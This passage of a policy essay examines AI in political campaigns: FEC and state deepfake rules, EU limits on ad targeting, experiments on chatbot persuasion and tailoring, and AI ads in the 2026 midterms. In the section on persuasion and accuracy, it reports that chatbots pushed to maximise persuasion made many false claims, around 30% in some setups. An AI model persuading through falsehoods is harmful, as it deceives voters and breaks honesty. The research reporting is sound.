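Cooksey also argued that a ban on deceptive AI ads would restrict political speech based on its content. Courts apply their most demanding test to such laws, and he expected the ban to fail because less restrictive measures, such as disclosure, were available. He added that AI could benefit democracy by lowering the cost of communication and helping campaigns aim their messages at "highly specific voter blocs." Two months earlier, CDT had asked companies to prohibit using AI for such targeting.

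Public Citizen replied that the First Amendment doesn't protect fraud. It accepted that the Constitution protects many political lies, because the victim can answer them and voters can judge for themselves. But it argued that a deepfake is harder to answer, since the victim can only deny what people think they have seen and heard. It pointed out that the Supreme Court has allowed laws that make political advertisers identify themselves, and that Public Citizen's proposed rule would let anyone publish a properly labeled deepfake.

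This is a strong defense of a narrow rule, but it doesn't support government restrictions on honest targeting. If speech loses constitutional protection because it is fraudulent, a truthful message about health costs stays protected regardless of who wrote or received it. Public Citizen said that its rule would not apply to the use of AI in campaigns generally. It also conceded that the rule could not cover deepfakes by outside groups, because this part of the law binds only candidates and their agents.

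#### What the commission decided

On September 19, 2024, the FEC declined to make a new rule on AI in campaign ads. It reasoned that the law is "technology neutral" and already applies to fraud committed with AI, so it would consider cases one at a time (*Artificial Intelligence in Campaign Ads*, 2024). It also issued an interpretive rule restating that existing law covers such fraud. The commissioners approved both the decision and the interpretive rule 5–1, according to the political consultants' association (AAPC, *FEC Issues No New Rulemaking in the use of AI*, 2024).

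The FEC's interpretive rule, *Fraudulent Misrepresentation of Campaign Authority* (2024), changed very little. It states that it binds neither the commission nor the public and creates no new duties. It doesn't settle the question that mattered, whether a deepfake that accurately names its sponsor breaks the law. In *FEC’s Spineless ‘Compromise’ Proposal Leaves U.S. Elections Vulnerable*, Public Citizen complained that the commission had resolved something "never in doubt," but took some comfort that it could still bring complaints about particular deepfakes.

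Two Democratic commissioners who supported the interpretive rule came closest to addressing targeting. Lindenbaum and Broussard (2024), in *Statement of Commissioners Dara Lindenbaum and Shana M. Broussard on Interpretive Rule*, warned that AI could worsen the threat that microtargeted misinformation poses to Black and brown communities and swing-state voters. Their concern was still false messages, and they looked to Congress and the states for broader solutions.

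Congress had set no national standard by August 2026. OpenAI supports a Senate bill, the Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act, which would prohibit people from knowingly distributing materially deceptive AI-generated content about federal candidates. The bill would not restrict truthful campaign emails, which OpenAI's own rules forbid.

### Labels and state laws

Tisler and Clapman (2024), in *Chatbots spread false information*, reported the Brennan Center's finding that state bills had dealt "almost exclusively" with deepfakes. They wanted legislators also to require campaigns and political action committees to disclose when they use generative AI to engage voters. A broad version of that rule would require a label on the message about health costs, but the campaign could still send it to whichever women it chose.

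The Center's detailed plan, published six months later, was narrower. In *An Agenda to Strengthen U.S. Democracy in the Age of AI*, Panditharatne, Norden and colleagues (2025) proposed labels for two kinds of campaign software: bots that hold continuing conversations with voters, and automated social media accounts that pose as people. A bot like the one Convos used in Wisconsin would have to identify itself, but an ordinary email would need no label even if a model had written all of it.

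The Center wanted these labels partly because of the risk of "unrestrained microtargeting," but a label that says "you are talking to a bot" does little to reduce that risk. A voter would learn that a machine was writing to her, but not why it had brought up health costs or what it was telling her father. If the problem with targeting is that nobody sees the whole campaign, telling her why the campaign had picked her and publishing every version of its message would help more. The agenda did call for public databases of political ads on large platforms, which would help with ads but not with private texts.

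Panditharatne and colleagues preferred labeling deepfakes to banning them, because courts are more willing to let governments require information than forbid speech. They wanted labels only on media that would leave a reasonable person with a significantly different understanding of what had happened, since a label on almost every ad would mean nothing. They reserved bans for especially harmful material, such as fakes meant to mislead people about where or how to vote.

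States have mostly followed this approach. In August 2026, 29 states had laws on election deepfakes in effect, according to a National Conference of State Legislatures count cited in Axios' *Voters face uneven AI deepfake protections* (2026). Minnesota and Texas ban political deepfakes for a set period before an election, and Maryland bans them all year. The other 26 states require disclosure. The Washington Post's figure of "more than 30" a month later probably includes California and Hawaii, which passed laws that courts have permanently blocked.

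Federal courts struck down two California laws on election deepfakes, for different reasons. The first would have required a disclaimer on a fake video, which many people took as satire, in which Kamala Harris seemed to disparage her own candidacy and record. A court blocked that law in 2024 and later ruled against it permanently, both times on First Amendment grounds. In 2025 a judge struck down the second law, which required large platforms to remove or label election deepfakes, because a federal statute protects platforms from liability for what their users post.

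Some state laws could still survive these rulings. The Brennan Center called the California law "unduly broad" and thought a well-drafted exemption for satire might have been appropriate. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favors limited government, suggested that narrow definitions could help disclosure laws survive. But if courts reject some rules against fabricated speech, they would almost certainly reject a ban on accurate campaign messages aimed at women under 40.

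Both states have since tried other approaches, neither of which would affect a truthful email. Hawaii passed a law in July 2026 against using deepfakes of people in ads without their consent, and California now relies partly on its general law on labeling AI-generated media.

Franz and Ridout (2026), in *We’ve tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*, found that many of the ads they tracked did not disclose the use of AI, which they attributed to the patchwork of state laws. An ad can legally go unlabeled if it runs in a state that doesn't require a label, or if the state's law doesn't cover that use of AI.

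Deepfake laws may also be aimed at the less common use of generative AI. In *Generative AI and Electoral Communications*, Chiacchiaro (2025) expected most campaigns to use the technology for otherwise legitimate communications at scale, including ads tailored to voters' personalities. If so, most AI-written campaign material will fall outside these laws.

### European limits on personal data

AlgorithmWatch's requests in Europe focused more on wrong answers than on persuasion. It wanted the authorities to use the Digital Services Act against chatbots that misinform voters. This EU law requires the largest platforms and search engines to assess and reduce risks to elections. AlgorithmWatch also wanted outside researchers to have access to the companies' data. In May 2024 the European Commission used the law to demand internal documents from Microsoft about the risks of Bing's generative features.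 Preventing chatbots from inventing scandals would resolve most of AlgorithmWatch's complaint, but it would not stop campaigns from tailoring their messages.

A separate EU regulation on political advertising, which has applied in full since October 2025, limits the use of personal data to choose who sees an online political ad. The advertiser or platform must have collected the data from the voters themselves, and each voter must have explicitly agreed to its use for political advertising. Even with consent, nobody may target ads by profiling people on especially sensitive data, such as health, ethnicity or political opinions. The regulation also bans targeting people more than a year below voting age.

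These rules apply whether a model, a consultant or the candidate wrote the ad. A European campaign could limit an ad on health costs to women under 40 if they had given their age and sex and agreed to this use, because neither age nor sex counts as especially sensitive data. It could not target women whose data suggested they were pregnant or ill. It would also have to tell viewers that it had targeted the ad and explain the main criteria, information that the Brennan Center's bot labels lack.

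The regulation has gaps. Its targeting limits cover online advertising but not posted letters, though general privacy law still applies to those. An exemption also lets parties write to their own members and newsletter subscribers. The limits concern who receives an ad, so they would not stop a campaign from publishing hundreds of AI-written versions for anyone to find.

The EU rules have also disadvantaged challengers, a concern CDT has raised. Google and Meta stopped selling political ads in the EU in the autumn of 2025, saying the regulation was unworkable or too uncertain. A small party that wants to reach women under 40 can no longer buy even an untargeted ad from either company, while a large party can still write to its long list of subscribers.

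## Whether AI-written targeting persuades, and what recent elections show

AI-written messages could persuade people even if tailoring adds nothing, though advocates often treat AI-written and AI-tailored persuasion as one threat. If a general letter about hospital funding wins over as many nurses as one written for nurses, a ban on demographic targeting will do little to protect them. Researchers have fairly consistently found that AI can change political opinions. They disagree about whether tailoring helps, and the largest study found only a small gain from it.

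### The first tests of tailored messages

Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, ran an experiment with 8,587 Americans, using messages that GPT-4 wrote in July 2023. Each message argued for a position on one of four issues, including NATO and digital privacy. GPT-4 tailored some messages using one to nine accurate details about the participant, such as age, occupation and party. It wrote others using false details, or general messages using none, and a control group read no message. Tailored messages raised support by 4.83 percentage points over the control group and general ones by 6.20, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Giving GPT-4 more details about a person didn't make its messages more persuasive either.

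Hackenburg and Margetts suggested that GPT-4 might have relied on stereotypes, or that the best argument for a policy may be the same for most people. They didn't conclude that tailoring can't work. In a later response to critics, *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), they said they expected other experiments to find an advantage for tailoring.

Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024), in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting in the age of generative artificial intelligence*, found a small effect from matching political ads to personality. ChatGPT rewrote ads to appeal to people high or low in openness to experience, a personality trait. About 800 British participants rated how persuasive the ads seemed on a five-point scale, and gave slightly higher ratings to ads that matched their own personality. The same test with the older GPT-3 narrowly missed statistical significance.

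Simchon and colleagues calculated from a simulation that matching would persuade an additional 2,490 people out of every 100,000. The simulation counted people as persuaded once their rating passed the middle of the scale. The study didn't measure whether anyone changed their mind about a policy or a candidate, so the figure doesn't show that matching could swing an election.

### Conversations with a chatbot

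The best evidence for tailoring comes from an experiment using debates. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 900 people to debate either another person or GPT-4 for about ten minutes on topics such as school uniforms. In half of the debates, the opponent received the participant's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment status and party.

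When GPT-4 had personal data about participants, the odds that they would agree more with their opponent after the debate were 81 percent higher than in debates between two people without such data. When GPT-4 lacked the data, the odds were 22 percent higher, a difference that was not statistically significant. These figures imply that giving GPT-4 the data raised the odds by about half.

On average, GPT-4 with personal data moved participants 0.36 points further on a five-point scale than a human opponent did. The 81 percent figure is not the share of people GPT-4 persuaded, and it is imprecise, with a plausible range from 26 to 161 percent. The effect was not statistically significant on the topics where opinions were strongest, which are probably the topics that matter most in an election.

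Much larger experiments found less benefit from tailoring. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (*Science*, December 2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested 19 models on 76,977 British adults and 707 political issues. Participants talked with a model for nine minutes on average, and the researchers compared them with people who had no persuasive conversation. To personalize the conversations, the researchers gave some models the participant's explanation of their views and trained others on demographic data. Overall, personalization added 0.43 percentage points to the persuasive effect, and no method of personalizing added more than one point. Telling the model to use plenty of facts and evidence raised the effect more, from 8.3 points to 10.6.

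Conversations were also 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. Some of that advantage may come from another kind of tailoring, since a chatbot can respond to whatever a voter brings up without looking her up in a database. However, *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that neither customized nor interactive messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

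*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), published in *Nature* the same month, tested whether chatbots could change support for candidates. Before national elections, 2,306 Americans, 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles talked with a chatbot that supported one of the two main candidates. On a 100-point scale of candidate preference, the groups that talked to rival chatbots ended up 2.9 points apart in the US, 10.0 in Canada and 9.9 in Poland. These gaps combine the effects of two chatbots supporting opposing candidates, so one campaign's chatbot would probably have moved people by less.

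In Poland, the gap shrank by 1.6 points when the chatbot did not personalize its arguments, a change that was not statistically significant. It shrank by 7.7 points when the chatbot avoided facts and evidence.

| Study | Participants | Tailored version compared with | What tailoring added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and Margetts | 8,587 | A general GPT-4 message | −1.4 points, not significant |
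| Simchon and colleagues | About 800 | Ads that matched personality less well | Slightly higher ratings |
| Salvi and colleagues | 900 | GPT-4 without personal data | About 50% higher odds of agreement |
| Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) | 76,977 | Chatbots without personal data | 0.43 points |
| Lin and colleagues, Poland | 2,118 | A chatbot that did not personalize | 1.6 points, not significant |

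The chatbots swayed American voters, though less than Canadians or Poles. The pro-Harris chatbot raised the share of participants who said they would vote for Kamala Harris by 2.1 points, and the pro-Trump chatbot raised Trump's share by 1.4. Likely Trump voters who discussed policy with the pro-Harris chatbot moved 3.9 points toward her on the preference scale, about four times the effect of ads tested in 2016 and 2020, according to AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026). Argyle, who wrote a commentary on the two December studies, told Science News in *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* that such a chatbot "shifts how warmly you feel" about an opposing candidate but not your view of your own.

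All of these experiments tested what to say to people, but targeting also includes choosing whom to contact, which may matter more. In the 2025 British study, an average conversation moved participants by 9.4 points, but it moved those who initially disagreed by 15.2, partly because their views could shift further. Finding those people could help a campaign far more than the 0.43 points gained from tailoring, provided they were willing to talk. CDT asked companies to stop campaigns from using AI to write messages or analyze voter data, and the weak results for tailored wording aren't evidence against restricting the data analysis.

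### Persuasive and inaccurate

The chatbots seem to persuade mainly by making many factual claims. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested newer models against 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, and 19 professional canvassers. The AI moved opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters and 5.9 points more than the canvassers. It wrote almost 300 words per reply, compared with 54 for the debaters. When the researchers held it to human length and speed, it only tied with debaters who had practiced against it. A campaign's texting bot would face a similar limit, because few voters will read a 300-word text message.

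Many of the claims were false. In the 2025 British study, Hackenburg and colleagues checked 466,769 claims and rated 81 percent of them accurate. But for one version of GPT-4o, accuracy fell from 78 percent to 62 percent when the researchers told it to rely on facts and evidence. In the most persuasive setups, about 30 percent of claims were inaccurate.

The falsehoods were probably a side effect, since telling a model to make things up did not make it more persuasive. David Rand, who worked on both December studies, told Science News that a chatbot that needs a million facts will "run out of good ones." In all three countries that Lin and colleagues studied, chatbots supporting right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims than those supporting their opponents. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, noted that this happened even though the researchers had told the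 models to stay factual.

Accuracy still varied widely between models in 2026, with some more accurate than the human persuaders and others much less accurate. Participants' sense that a partner had lied was almost unrelated to the share of false claims (a correlation of 0.05).

So a campaign that intends to be honest may still send false messages if it asks a model to be as persuasive as possible. This makes it harder in practice to separate deceptive content from honest persuasion. This risk supports requiring campaigns to check what their bots say, but it has little to do with targeting, because a general message can contain the same errors.

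### From a survey to a campaign

People in these experiments had agreed to take part, and the researchers paid them. In the 2026 study, a typical persuasive conversation about politics lasted 14 minutes, but most people who get a text from a campaign never reply.

A simple illustration shows how much this matters. Suppose a campaign texts 100,000 people, 2 percent of them have a conversation with its bot, and support for the candidate rises by 3 points among those who do:

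100,000 × 0.02 × 0.03 = 60 votes

If all 100,000 had talked to the bot, the same effect would have produced 3,000 votes. These assumptions aren't pessimistic. The 3-point effect is slightly larger than what either chatbot added to its candidate's vote share in the American experiment, and the 2 percent response rate is about twice what Convos got in Wisconsin. If tailoring added another 0.43 points, it would bring in about nine more votes from the 2 percent who respond.

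Sixty votes can decide a city council seat or a very close legislative race. The margin changes by 120 if all 60 people would otherwise have voted for the opponent, and by 60 if they would have stayed home. George W. Bush won Florida in 2000 by 537 votes. On the same assumptions, reversing that result by switching his voters would have taken about 450,000 texts, which a presidential campaign could easily send. But no campaign can know in advance which state will be that close.

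The effect also fades with time. About a third of it remained a month later in the American experiment, according to Vargiu and Nai, which would reduce the 60 votes to about 20 if the conversations took place in early October. When Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted participants in their 2026 study after five to ten months, an initial effect of 12.9 points had fallen to 1.9. A campaign would therefore do best to hold these conversations in the last days before the vote, or to repeat them.

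Effects found in surveys can also disappear outside them. During the 2024 election, Kousser and colleagues ran a field experiment to test whether a public information campaign that didn't involve AI could increase conservative Texans' trust in elections. According to Scimex's *For sceptical US conservatives, public information campaigns did not increase trust in elections*, the campaign raised neither turnout nor general confidence in elections, although similar messages had worked well in survey experiments.

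No published field experiment appears to have measured whether AI persuasion changes actual votes. The closest evidence concerns donations. In the last of their 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues let participants give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to either an AI or a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity. The AI increased the average gift by 21 pence, and the canvassers increased it by 7. Giving away a few pence of a bonus is much easier than changing one's vote, however. When the researchers offered participants another chance to donate about four and a half months later, they could no longer detect either effect.

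#### Whether telling voters helps

Telling voters what a message is might help them resist it, but the evidence suggests that this depends on what the notice says. Research cited by Hackenburg and colleagues found that labeling a message as AI-generated did not reduce its effect. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that telling people a chatbot intends to persuade them does reduce persuasion. The Brennan Center's proposed bot labels would therefore probably do more good if they also said which campaign the bot was trying to help.

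Even then, a notice wouldn't solve the problem. Participants in the *Nature* experiments knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, *Artificial intelligence*, 2025), and many changed their views anyway. Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025) tested pop-up warnings on ads matched to people's personalities, and the matched ads kept a persuasive advantage (*Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*).

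### Two explanations for 2024

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Don't Panic Yet*, Simon and Altay argued that predictions of AI disrupting the 2024 elections were alarmist because persuading large numbers of people is hard. Campaigns struggle to reach the people they want, AI microtargeting has limited effects, and people vote largely according to their circumstances, culture and existing loyalties. Simon and Altay also thought that politicians' own conduct mattered more than AI-generated content, and saw the alarm as part of a cycle of panics about new technology.

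The *Science* and *Nature* studies complicate this argument but don't refute it. They found larger effects than most political advertising achieves, so persuading people may be easier than Simon and Altay suggested once they are talking to a chatbot. But tailoring added little, which supports Simon and Altay's view of microtargeting, and their point about reaching people is also the reason the 3,000 votes fall to 60.

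CDT's *Promise and Peril* (Jackson and Harper, 2025) offered a different explanation. Based on 20 interviews, it found that campaigns had held back largely because they feared voters would punish them. Harper told Route Fifty (*AI's elections impact likely to grow next year, report warns*, 2025) that the norms behind this restraint "are crumbling," citing AI-generated videos that the White House and Trump had posted, some of which denigrated protesters and political opponents.

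If Jackson and Harper are right, 2024 was a poor test of what AI can do in an election, because the people best placed to use it mostly chose not to. But twenty interviews can't establish how common that motive was, and consultants have an obvious reason to describe their restraint as principled or prudent. The explanation is also mainly about deepfakes. It is much less clear that a campaign would fear punishment for an accurate email that a model wrote, since voters would rarely find out. Voters might object to a bot that identified itself, however. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) asked people in the US and the UK to imagine a campaigner or a chatbot contacting them, and reported a penalty for using AI in both countries.

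The two explanations are compatible. Campaigns may have avoided deepfakes because they feared a backlash, and deepfakes may also be worse at changing votes than their critics assumed. The explanations differ on what to expect once the fear fades. Jackson and Harper's implies that AI content will increase, and Simon and Altay's implies that more of it won't necessarily change many votes.

### AI advertising in the 2026 midterms

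The midterms gave some support to the prediction of more content. The Republican Party's Senate campaign committee made a realistic AI video of James Talarico, the Democratic candidate in Texas, reading social media posts he had written years earlier. The fake Talarico also added comments such as "So true." A small "AI-generated" label appeared in the corner, according to The Express Tribune (2026). A group called Citizens for Sanity posted six more AI ads mocking him, and PolitiFact reported that both parties had used the technology in the Texas primaries. The Republican committee presumably didn't expect voters to punish it for its ad.

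The most careful count comes from the Wesleyan Media Project, the academic group that Franz and Ridout help direct. By September 4, it had identified at least 164 ads made or enhanced with AI, with just under $80 million spent on them (*Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican*, 2026). Republican candidates and their allies sponsored 80 percent of the ads, and Democratic candidates and their allies sponsored 11 percent. Sixty-nine percent of the ads had no disclaimer about AI.

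In May, the Wesleyan Media Project's *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* had reported only 33 ads and about $20 million, and 20 of those ads had first run since the beginning of April. The growth is partly real, but campaigns always advertise more as an election approaches, and the project also seems to have widened its search. Its own monitoring covered deepfakes in May, but by September it also covered other AI visuals.

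The 164 ads therefore include deepfakes and ads with any other detectable use of AI, such as a generated background. The total is certainly too low, because the project can't identify every ad that used AI, and a script that a model wrote usually leaves no visible sign. The total also doesn't measure tailoring, since an ad could use AI and still be the same for everyone who sees it. The count excludes texts and emails, where campaigns are most likely to use a language model to tailor their messages.

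The American Association of Political Consultants' *Artificial Intelligence in Political Consulting* (2026), a survey of 213 of its members, also found that AI adoption was growing rapidly. But adoption can mean summarizing a poll as well as running a persuasion bot, so the finding doesn't show how much AI-written persuasion has grown.

None of these figures shows an effect on votes. Sponsors spent the $80 million to show the ads, and they might have spent the same amount on ads made without AI. Comparing the results of races with and without AI ads wouldn't show an effect either, because sponsors spend most where a race is already close and most of the ads supported one party.

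A campaign could test whether its bot influences voters by randomly choosing which ones it contacts. Public records would show whether those voters turned out at a higher rate than the others. Because ballots are secret, the campaign would have to ask people whom they voted for. Campaigns have little reason to publish the results. Schneier on Security's *AI Is Changing How Politics Is Practiced in America* (2025) predicted that the most important uses of AI in the midterms might not become known until 2027 or later.
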